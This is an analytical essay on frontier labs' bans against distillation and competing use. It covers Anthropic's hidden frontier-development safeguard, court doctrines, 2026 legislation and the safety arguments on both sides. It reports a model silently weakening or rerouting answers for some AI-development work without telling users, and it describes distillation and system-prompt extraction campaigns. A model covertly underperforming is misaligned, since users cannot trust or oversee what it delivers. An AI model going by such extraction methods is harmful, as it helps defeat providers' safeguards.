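| Anthropic's frontier-development safeguard | Not targeted | Rerouted or blocked for some work |
| Account bans and regional checks | Access removed | Access removed |

A lab that wants to prevent both distillation and the use of its model for frontier AI development needs both kinds of safeguard. Withholding the model's reasoning doesn't stop an engineer who only needs working code, and the frontier-development safeguard doesn't stop another lab from collecting thousands of answers to ordinary database questions, since those questions don't concern AI development.

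In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to score answers against a rubric, and Zhipu and Xiaomi later used it to judge the quality of training material. The contracts generally forbid this kind of grading when it helps build a rival model, but a classifier designed to detect attempts to extract reasoning could easily miss it, because companies grade text for many ordinary reasons, such as checking customer service replies.

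The frontier-development safeguard would also have done little to stop Alibaba's engineering work as Anthropic describes it. The campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the Claude apps send flagged Fable requests to an Opus model.

OpenAI and Google don't appear to have an equivalent of Anthropic's hidden safeguard. The defences OpenAI announced this autumn protect its models' reasoning from extraction, and Google's February report was also about extraction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treats AI self-improvement as a serious risk, but the main precaution it calls for is stronger security around the model rather than refusing to help outside researchers. A lab could still weaken answers without announcing it, and the public learned of Anthropic's safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it.

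If Fable 5 reroutes a question from an engineer at a rival lab, the engineer can therefore probably get a full answer from OpenAI's or Google's best model, where the only barrier is the contract.

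## Whether the clauses hold in court

No AI lab appears to have sued anyone for distilling its model or breaking a competing-use clause, so it is uncertain whether a court would enforce one. The fullest argument that the clauses are weak is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They consider bans on competition the least likely of all AI terms to survive a challenge.

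The most detailed reply, Variant's *License to Distill*, accepts much of their argument but separates getting access to a model from training on its answers. Variant thinks labs have weak claims over the training and much stronger ones over access through fake accounts. It is an investment firm that wants smaller companies to be able to distil, so its view that some of the labs' claims are strong is more credible.

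### Why the labs rely on contract

Copyright holders can sue anyone who copies their work, including people who never agreed to any terms. A lab probably can't do this with its model's output, because American copyright protects only works with a human author. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that a federal court ruled this way in 2023 and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025. The US Copyright Office also says that someone who only writes a prompt generally isn't the author of the output. A user who heavily rewrites an answer may own copyright in the changes, but that doesn't help the lab.

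Some scholars argue that the people who build a model could count as authors of its output. Even if the scholars are right, labs generally assign their rights in the output to the user, so most labs would have no such rights left to enforce.

Suing over copyright would also be awkward for the labs. When authors sued Anthropic for training on their books, it argued that the training was fair use, which is copying the law permits without the owner's consent. The court accepted this for the training, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A distiller could make the same argument about Claude's answers. Anthropic could reply that a distilled model competes directly with Claude, while Claude doesn't replace a novel, but it would still be asking a court to narrow the fair use defence it relied on itself.

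Henderson and Lemley think a model's parameters probably aren't protected by copyright either, since they are set by training software and are functional rather than expressive. Distilling a closed model doesn't involve copying its parameters, so this matters mainly for open-weight licences. These licences normally rely on copyright, so anyone who breaks their conditions loses permission to copy the model. Without copyright, the maker would have to prove that each person who downloaded the model had agreed to a contract.

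### Whether the customer agreed

American courts generally enforce online terms if the site gave users reasonable notice and they took some action to accept. Anthropic asks people to accept its terms when they create an account, which courts routinely treat as agreement. Whether ChatGPT users had agreed was less clear in October 2024, when people could use it without logging in and the home page only linked to the terms. Even so, Henderson and Lemley think a conspicuous link satisfies most courts.

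People who never log in can sometimes avoid liability under a website's terms. In January 2024, a federal court rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had collected public pages without using an account. The ruling offers little help to someone distilling a model through an API, because API access requires an account and a key.

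Anthropic has also been the defendant in a dispute over terms of use. Reddit sued it in June 2025 for collecting Reddit posts to train Claude, and the judge found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, a law review essay, argues that a company has actual notice of a site's terms once its bot has collected the page that contains them. If that is right, a lab could hardly deny that its engineer had notice after clicking "accept". If the accounts were fake, though, the lab enforcing its terms would have to prove who clicked.

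### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal law can override it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides a state-law claim when two conditions are met. The material must be of a kind that copyright deals with, such as text, and the claim must protect a right equivalent to one in copyright, such as control over copying. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) sets out this test. Most courts hold that even text without copyright meets the first condition. Otherwise, a state could give companies exclusive control over facts and ideas that Congress had left free.

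Courts disagree about the second condition. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a telephone database, even though the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agreed to it. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI training data, relies on this case to argue that contracts can restrict training even where copyright law permits it. The argument would protect the labs' output as well as the data they collect from others.

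Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for displaying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same. But Google displayed the text to its users, whereas a distiller trains a model on the text and usually publishes none of it, so a lab could argue that its terms restrict how the text is used, not whether it is copied.

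*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is a greater threat to the labs. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them, which X's terms prohibited. Judge William Alsup accepted that section 301 usually leaves contracts alone, but dismissed the claim because enforcing X's terms would undermine the purposes of copyright law. He identified three conflicts:

- X wanted to stop others from copying posts that belonged to its users, although it had only a non-exclusive licence to them.
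- X's ban would have removed the public's right to make fair use of the posts.
- X would have gained control over material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and "likes".

Alsup, quoted by Courthouse News, said X didn't take ownership of the posts because it would then risk losing its legal protection against liability for what users write. A lab doesn't even have that option, because its output probably has no copyright to own.

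Henderson and Lemley argue that all three conflicts arise with AI terms. The labs tell users that they own the output, then restrict what they can do with it. They rely on fair use when they train on other people's work but deny it to people who train on theirs. They also seek control over text that probably has no copyright. *Shadow Derivatives*, another law review essay, urges courts to scrutinize contracts that give a company exclusive control over learning that copyright law does not restrict.

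But Alsup wrote in the ruling that he wasn't concerned with contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties, so a lab's individual agreement with a large customer would be safer than its standard terms. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) explains that he also exempted state laws that protect interests outside copyright, such as privacy. So a lab could argue that its ban protects public safety, though this would be more convincing if the ban applied to dangerous models whether or not they competed with the lab's own.

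Variant adds that most of the pre-emption defences that succeeded involved free public websites, while API customers pay for access. X and Bright Data settled in June 2025 before any appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the decision, and other judges don't have to follow it.

In March 2026, another judge in the same district, Trina Thompson, reached a different result in the Reddit case. Anthropic had moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* reports that Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. She decided only which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has since raised pre-emption again in state court.

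Anthropic is therefore arguing that copyright law overrides Reddit's restrictions while it relies on similar restrictions for Claude. Nothing formally prevents it from taking the opposite position in a case against a distiller, but the distiller's lawyers would quote its filings. If Anthropic beats Reddit on this point, it will also weaken its own clause against building competing models.

The strength of a pre-emption defence also depends on the clause's wording. OpenAI's output restriction controls what people do with a text, which is close to what copyright does. Anthropic's commercial ban also applies to an engineer who asks Claude to debug a rival's training code, which copyright law barely covers. That engineer would have a weaker pre-emption defence than someone who trained a model on Claude's answers. Rules against giving false account details and evading bans are probably the least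 vulnerable to pre-emption, because they concern access rather than copying.

### Proving a loss

Even a valid contract claim can fail if the lab can't prove harm. In X's case against Bright Data, Alsup wrote that "A breach of contract without damage is not actionable". X's complaints about strained servers and a damaged reputation were too vague, and it couldn't rely on the lost value of the posts because copyright law overrode that part of its claim. Alsup (2024) summarised the failure in a later order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, saying X hadn't shown that Bright Data gained access without authorisation and caused damage.

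A customer who distils a model through the API has paid for every answer, so the lab's loss must come from the competition that follows. Suppose a start-up distils Claude and 1,000 people cancel their $20 monthly Claude subscriptions to use its chatbot instead. Anthropic loses $240,000 a year in revenue, but some of those people may have left because the chatbot was cheaper, or because the open-weight model it was built on was already good. Anthropic would need to estimate how many left because of what the start-up copied. If the start-up had accepted the commercial terms, Anthropic would also have to overcome the exclusion of lost profits in those terms.

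A lab may therefore care more about an injunction, a court order to stop the breach. American courts normally grant one only if money wouldn't repair the harm. According to *One Claude to Rule Them All* (2026), by the investment firm Nazaré Ventures, Anthropic's terms make users agree in advance that a breach causes "irreparable" harm, give up the right to oppose an injunction and pay Anthropic's legal fees. The firm doubts these terms would hold up, and a court would usually decide for itself whether the harm was irreparable.

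An injunction would work best while the customer was still collecting answers, since no court can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### People who never agreed

A customer can post a model's answers online, as happened with Stanford's Alpaca data, and someone who never accepted the lab's terms can train on them without breaching those terms. Copyright would normally let the lab sue that person, but without it the lab has little legal recourse.

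Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions that bind each new owner of a product, such as a copy of a program. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would do this for AI output, because the lab disclaims ownership of the text and attaches no contract to it.

The stranger is less safe if he arranged for the customer to pass him the output. A lab could accuse him of working with the customer to break the contract, or of inducing the breach, though he could argue that those claims are pre-empted too. Henderson and Lemley thought the customer often wouldn't be in breach, since AI companies rarely restricted sharing. That is less true of Anthropic, whose commercial terms forbid helping a third party build a competitor. The stranger may also have accepted a separate contract that covers output other people generated, as Google's general terms appear to do for Gemini's answers.

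The same gap applies to a model that someone else has distilled. In July 2026, the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot disputes. Days later, Moonshot published K3's weights. Even if the accusation is true, an American company that downloads K3 and trains on its answers must follow K3's licence but has promised Anthropic nothing about them. Variant expects American labs to lobby for laws against using Chinese models partly for this reason.

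### Trade secrets and computer access

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means". Under the federal statute, these include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is studying a product to learn how it works.

A lab sells its model's answers, so a single answer is hardly a secret. The lab would have to claim that millions of answers together reveal something secret about the model. No court has yet accepted this argument. In the closest supporting case, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that this could be an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

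Hidden reasoning is probably a better candidate for a trade secret, because labs deliberately withhold it. A pending case may test a similar claim. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its competitor Doximity in 2025, alleging that Doximity had used fake medical credentials to extract OpenEvidence's system prompts, the hidden instructions that guide a model.

Another dispute is whether breaking a competing-use clause is enough to make distillation improper. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that a customer who knowingly breaks an anti-distillation term can't claim to be reverse engineering lawfully. Henderson and Lemley object that a company could then use standard terms to take away the right to reverse engineer, which trade secret law deliberately preserves. Courts have split over bans on reverse engineering software. One appeals court refused to enforce such a ban in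 1988, and another enforced one in 2003.

The main American law on computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which was written to deal with hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by misusing access they were given. A customer who distils Claude through a valid account therefore probably doesn't break it. That changes if a banned customer returns under a false name. Anthropic would still need to show a loss of at least $5,000 to sue, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating the intrusion counts.

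Anthropic could also claim interference with its servers, but in California that claim requires harm to the computers or their use, which ordinary paid requests don't cause. A Chinese lab that uses thousands of fake accounts faces several plausible claims, though American judgments are hard to enforce in China. A university that distils a model under its own name faces little besides the contract claim.

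### When competition law could void a ban

American antitrust law generally lets companies choose their customers, so Anthropic could almost always refuse to sell to a rival lab. Selling to everyone on condition that they don't use the product to compete is riskier, because the condition is an agreement that restricts competition.

*Crowder v. LinkedIn* is the closest American case. The plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn gave potential competitors access to its API only if they promised not to build competing products. In March 2024, a federal judge allowed their monopolisation claims to proceed, but noted that LinkedIn's agreements might not contain such a promise. No court has yet decided whether the alleged conditions were unlawful.

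Henderson and Lemley compare the labs' clauses to agreements between competitors not to compete, which courts often strike down. That comparison goes too far, because Anthropic's customers may build a rival chatbot without using Claude, and they can use an open-weight model instead. Under California law, which governs Anthropic's commercial terms outside Europe, courts generally judge a restriction between businesses by whether it harms competition more than it helps. The California Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020). A distiller challenging the clause would have to show that it harms the market, not only the distiller.

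That would be difficult while several labs sell similar models. It would be easier against a lab whose models were far better than anyone else's, especially if competitors couldn't realistically build a product without them. A court might also be more sceptical of a broad ban on competing products than of a narrow ban on using a model's answers to copy it.

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and a clause that breaks it is void. EU rules exempt many supply contracts if neither company has more than 30% of its market, but the exemption generally doesn't cover sales between competitors, so a rival lab's API contract might need its own assessment. Authorities can also consider the combined effect of similar contracts across a market, which matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ban using their models to build competing ones.

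Article 102 applies only to dominant companies and prohibits them from limiting technical development in ways that harm consumers. EU courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50%. If a dominant lab banned its customers from building any similar product, a regulator could plausibly call that an abuse. A ban limited to close copies of the lab's own model would be easier to justify as protection for its investment. Lawyers in Europe have started debating distillation, for example in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026). No EU court or regulator appears to have ruled on a competing-use clause.

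A dispute over licensed data may give the labs some guidance before any of these questions reaches a court. The legal research company Fastcase has sued Alexi, alleging that Alexi breached their licence by using Fastcase's database to train a competing AI product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Alexi denied any breach before the suit. A ruling for Fastcase would support contractual limits on training, but its licence is easier to defend than a lab's standard terms because it covered a specific database for an agreed purpose.

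### Bills and government action in 2026

The American government has responded to distillation mainly as a problem of foreign competition and national security.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Sets out the government's concerns about foreign distillation | Issued April 23 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Identify foreign distillers publicly and allow export restrictions and sanctions against them | Approved by a House committee in April; apparently not law |
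| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Let labs share information about distillation and other threats | Introduced in July; apparently not law |
| Bill on federal distillation guidance | Have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on foreign distillation | Proposed in October; apparently not law |

In its memorandum, the White House alleges that foreign entities, mainly in China, are distilling American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A memorandum can guide federal agencies, but it can't create a new offence or make a private contract enforceable.

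H.R. 8283 would go furthest. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would order an assessment of attacks on closed American models and create a public list of the attackers. The government could then put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their property in the United States, and the first attackers could be named within 210 days of the bill becoming law, according to Legisletter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

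The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS. The bill still needed a full House vote. In July, Maldonado (2026) supported the bill's aim in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but called for changes so that it wouldn't discourage legitimate research.

The Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List without a new law, and IAPS recommended in March that the government consider doing so. But listing a company may not stop it from distilling models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, yet Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude in 2026. Export restrictions can make it harder for a company to buy chips, but they don't prevent it from opening accounts under false names.

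Attackers can move from one lab to another, but competing labs that exchange information about customers may worry about antitrust law. To address this, the July bill would let developers share information about threats and coordinate their responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, the sponsors' announcement from Representative Whitesides's office. The October proposal would add federal guidance, according to Johnson's (2026) *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

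All three bills focus on foreign attackers, so they would do little to settle whether Anthropic could enforce its ban against an American start-up that paid for its API access. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be introduced again.

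## The case for and against barring competing models

Labs defend competing-use clauses partly as a way to protect their investment and partly as a safety measure. Both arguments give some support to a ban on large-scale copying of a frontier model, but neither easily justifies a ban as broad as Anthropic's.

### Protecting an investment

A lab spends heavily to train a model and earns the money back by selling access to it. A rival that copies much of the model's ability from its answers has less money to earn back, so it can charge less. If this happened every time, labs would have less reason to pay for the next model.

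Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks it is acceptable for Anthropic to refuse to help competitors, even if its motives are partly commercial. He condemned the weakening of Fable 5's answers because it was hidden. He would accept Anthropic moving competitors to a weaker model, closing their accounts or selling only to approved buyers, if it did so openly.

That position is reasonable for one supplier among several, but it is harder to defend when all the leading labs turn away the same customers, who then have to rely on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1.

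The investment argument also justifies some restrictions better than others. A rival that trains on Claude's answers gets part of what Anthropic paid to create. A start-up that has Claude write a coding assistant, which then runs on another company's model, gets only code, which Anthropic sells to everyone. The start-up may take subscribers from Anthropic without copying Claude.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher formerly at Google Brain, compares Anthropic's restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software with its tools. The comparison is a little unfair, because Claude might do the programmer's thinking, while a word processor doesn't. Claude might also reveal Anthropic's methods if the company trained it on internal documents. These are reasons to restrict help with a few technical subjects, such as the design of training systems, but they don't apply to a coding assistant.

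### Copies without safeguards

Anthropic argued in February that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is plausible given how distillation works. Some of Claude's safeguards are classifiers that run outside the model, so a student model trained on Claude's answers doesn't acquire them. Claude's refusals could teach the student to refuse, but developers commonly filter refusals out of the training data.

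A careful developer can put safeguards back, though. A university could distil Claude, train the student model to refuse dangerous requests, and keep the weights private until the model passed independent tests. The university would still break Anthropic's terms if the student was a general chatbot. A lab that built a powerful model without Claude's help or any safeguards would not break them. The clause separates developers by where they got help, which is a poor guide to how careful they are.

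### Speeding up a dangerous technology

In section 6.1 of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered how its own work might speed up other developers. They could distil its models, learn its methods from leaks or by studying its products, or benefit from the investment and computing power that its commercial success attracts. Some might then build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic didn't discuss customers who use Claude to do engineering work, although in June it cited the same concern to justify limiting that kind of help.

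Anthropic also wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. It gave reasons on both sides.

| How faster development could increase risk | How faster development could reduce risk |
|---|---|
| Less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous | Democracies may keep their lead over authoritarian governments |
| Less time to improve safety practices before AI becomes very powerful | Developers may build advanced AI with something like today's methods, which Anthropic thinks tend to avoid the training most likely to produce dangerous goals |
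| Less time for the public and governments to understand AI, adapt and regulate | Advanced AI may arrive before computing hardware is at its most plentiful, which could limit further acceleration and imbalances of power |

The reasons in the left column apply to Anthropic's own research as much as to a customer's. The point about democracies even counts against a ban on all competitors, because an American lab that used Claude to build a better model could extend the democracies' lead. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports denying Claude to developers who work for authoritarian governments, and perhaps to careless developers, more clearly than it supports denying Claude to all competitors.

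The case for restricting engineering help has grown stronger since February. In August, Anthropic reported signs that its models were getting better at automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The more of a researcher's work a model can do, the more a rival gains by using it. But a rival that Anthropic turns away can still get help from OpenAI's or Google's models.

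### The lab that keeps its best model

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, thinks the restriction makes AI more dangerous. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that "Anthropic has chosen the opposite of the safe path". Anthropic uses its top model for frontier research while hindering others who try to do the same, he argued, so the frontier still advances and Anthropic's lead grows.

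Anthropic's August risk report gives him some support. Anthropic has a stronger internal model, Model 2, which it does not plan to release. Its researchers use the model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE. Zvi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Zvi thought there could be good reasons to hold Model 2 back, including the danger that releasing it would accelerate others.

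Anthropic would still have this advantage without a competing-use clause, since it doesn't have to release every model it builds. Dropping the clause would let rivals use Fable 5 for their research, which might reduce the advantage but wouldn't eliminate it.

Anthropic's response to the charge that it restrains everyone but itself is that pausing alone would let the "least cautious" developers catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but it won't pause alone. In its February risk report, it also said that working at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that other labs can adopt and gives it more credibility when it advises governments. By this reasoning, protecting Anthropic's lead is a safety measure.

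That argument may persuade anyone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals. But OpenAI and Google could defend their own bans the same way, and the three labs can't all be the most careful. If the justification depends on which lab is ahead, outsiders need a way to check that lab's conduct, and the ban makes some of that checking harder.

### Published research and independent researchers

Ng also objects that the labs depend on research that others gave away. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and Anthropic built its business on it. Anthropic could reply that using a published idea is different from using a competitor's model to do engineering work. Anthropic says it publishes most of its longer-term safety research.

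Ng's argument is more persuasive as a warning about what would happen if everyone stopped sharing. AI research would probably slow, and fewer companies could enter the field. Ng would count the slowdown as a loss, but someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly might welcome it. They disagree about the ban partly because they disagree about whether faster progress is good.

Nathan Lambert, writing as natolambert, argues that science works by having many independent people test each other's ideas, so it can't "advance only within a monolith." His objection doesn't depend on the speed of progress, and it applies to safety research as well. Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can pass on hacking abilities even when few of the training answers concern hacking. An outside group that repeated the experiment by training a general chat model on Claude's answers would break Anthropic's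 terms.

The group could use an open-weight teacher instead, which would be good enough for many experiments, but not for testing Anthropic's claims about Claude. Researchers would also depend on open models, many of them Chinese, and American officials have considered restricting Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research".

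Some of the harm to research comes from people avoiding the model altogether. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the company's restrictions would hamper AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, Goldman reported. The ban on competing models wouldn't normally cover a program that finds tumours. But one reader of Lambert's post, who develops language models for genomes, wrote that they wouldn't even try talking to Fable. That researcher may have been thinking of the biology safeguards as much as the one for AI development. Anthropic's estimate that the AI development safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic can't include questions that people decided not to ask.

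### Labs that trained on other people's work

Critics also accuse the labs of hypocrisy for training their models on books and web pages without the authors' permission, then objecting when others train on their models' answers.

The labs can reply that distillers who opened accounts promised not to distill, whereas authors usually had no such agreement with the labs. But that doesn't make the labs look better, because many authors never had a chance to ask for an agreement, and an honest API customer at least pays for the answers.

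A lab's inconsistency doesn't make its ban wrong. Someone who thinks training without permission exploits authors can consistently object to unauthorised distillation too. A lab's position is harder to defend, because it has to call its own training fair learning and a customer's training misuse. Its best defence is that the customer agreed not to train competing models, but that doesn't settle whether the lab should have required the agreement.

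Anthropic could make the arrangement more equal by letting consumers who share their conversations for training use the answers they received to train their own small models.

### How narrow a safety ban could be

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a more precise safety rule. In a July post on open-weight models, published by Anthropic, he called on governments to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He welcomed industry proposals to entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

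Anthropic's competing-use clause has no exemption for weak models. It could cover a tiny model that writes stories for toddlers, and it covers a rival coding assistant that involves no new model. Safety does not seem to require Anthropic to forbid a university from using Claude to train a chatbot too weak to need a safety test.

Anthropic could reply that broad rules are easier to enforce, because anyone distilling a frontier model would claim to be building something harmless. But people who open accounts under false names already ignore the rules, so broadening them mostly restricts honest customers.

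Several narrower rules would keep some of the protection.

| Narrower rule | Who would benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban competing models but not other products | Start-ups that build software | Small, harmless chat models remain forbidden |
| Ban only models above a tested level of ability | Students, universities and small companies | Developers learn the result only after training |
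| Approve developers who meet a published safety standard | Careful rivals | Anthropic would be judging its competitors |
| Exempt vetted academics and non-profits | Independent researchers | Published methods and weights are available to everyone |

OpenAI's business terms and the Gemini API terms already limit their bans to competing models. Anthropic could do the same with little loss of safety, because a coding assistant that runs on an existing model doesn't create a new model.

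Limiting the ban to models above a certain level of ability would be harder. Regulators often estimate a model's ability from the computing power used to train it, but distillation makes that estimate unreliable. Training the s1 model on Gemini's reasoning took only about seven processor-hours. A lab would have to test the finished model instead. It could permit the training and make publication of the weights depend on the test results.

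### Access for academics and non-profits

Anthropic doesn't appear to have adopted Lambert's proposal to exempt academics and non-profit researchers from the safeguard on AI development, but its plans for biology suggest how an exemption could work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still on, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust Based AI Access*. Anthropic could likewise turn off the frontier-development classifier for a vetted AI researcher and keep its other safeguards on.

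A group that wanted to train a chat model on Claude's answers would still need separate written approval. Anthropic might let a doctoral student ask Claude about distributed training without letting the student train a model on its answers. It might let another group distil Claude for a private experiment, but require safety tests before the group released the weights. Publishing a description of the experiment would usually be less risky than releasing the model.

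Anthropic would also have to decide who qualifies, and it has an interest in favouring researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Published criteria and an outside panel to hear appeals would reduce that problem. They wouldn't fully answer Lambert's objection, because researchers would still need a company's permission to study its models. For work that doesn't require a frontier model, an open-weight model gives researchers more independence.

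### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models started a public argument in the industry. Axios reported on July 22 that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Two days later, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the government to avoid premature restrictions. The signatories argued that open models increase competition and let more people find and fix safety problems.

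OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the following weekend, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic was not among them, and it doesn't appear to have signed since.

Amodei responded on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter that they widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defence could take years. Besides testing, he wanted tighter controls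 on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was unconvinced and noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. Commercial interests explain more than Anthropic's position. Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, while OpenAI signed despite earning its money mainly from closed models.

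OpenAI and Google could sign the letter without changing their terms, which still barred developers from training a rival chatbot on GPT's or Gemini's answers. In the letter, the companies defended distillation as part of a "long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address them. A competing-use clause could be one of those commercial frameworks. Amodei endorsed the same approach, so his position on distillation was closer to the signatories' than Anthropic's absence from the letter suggested.
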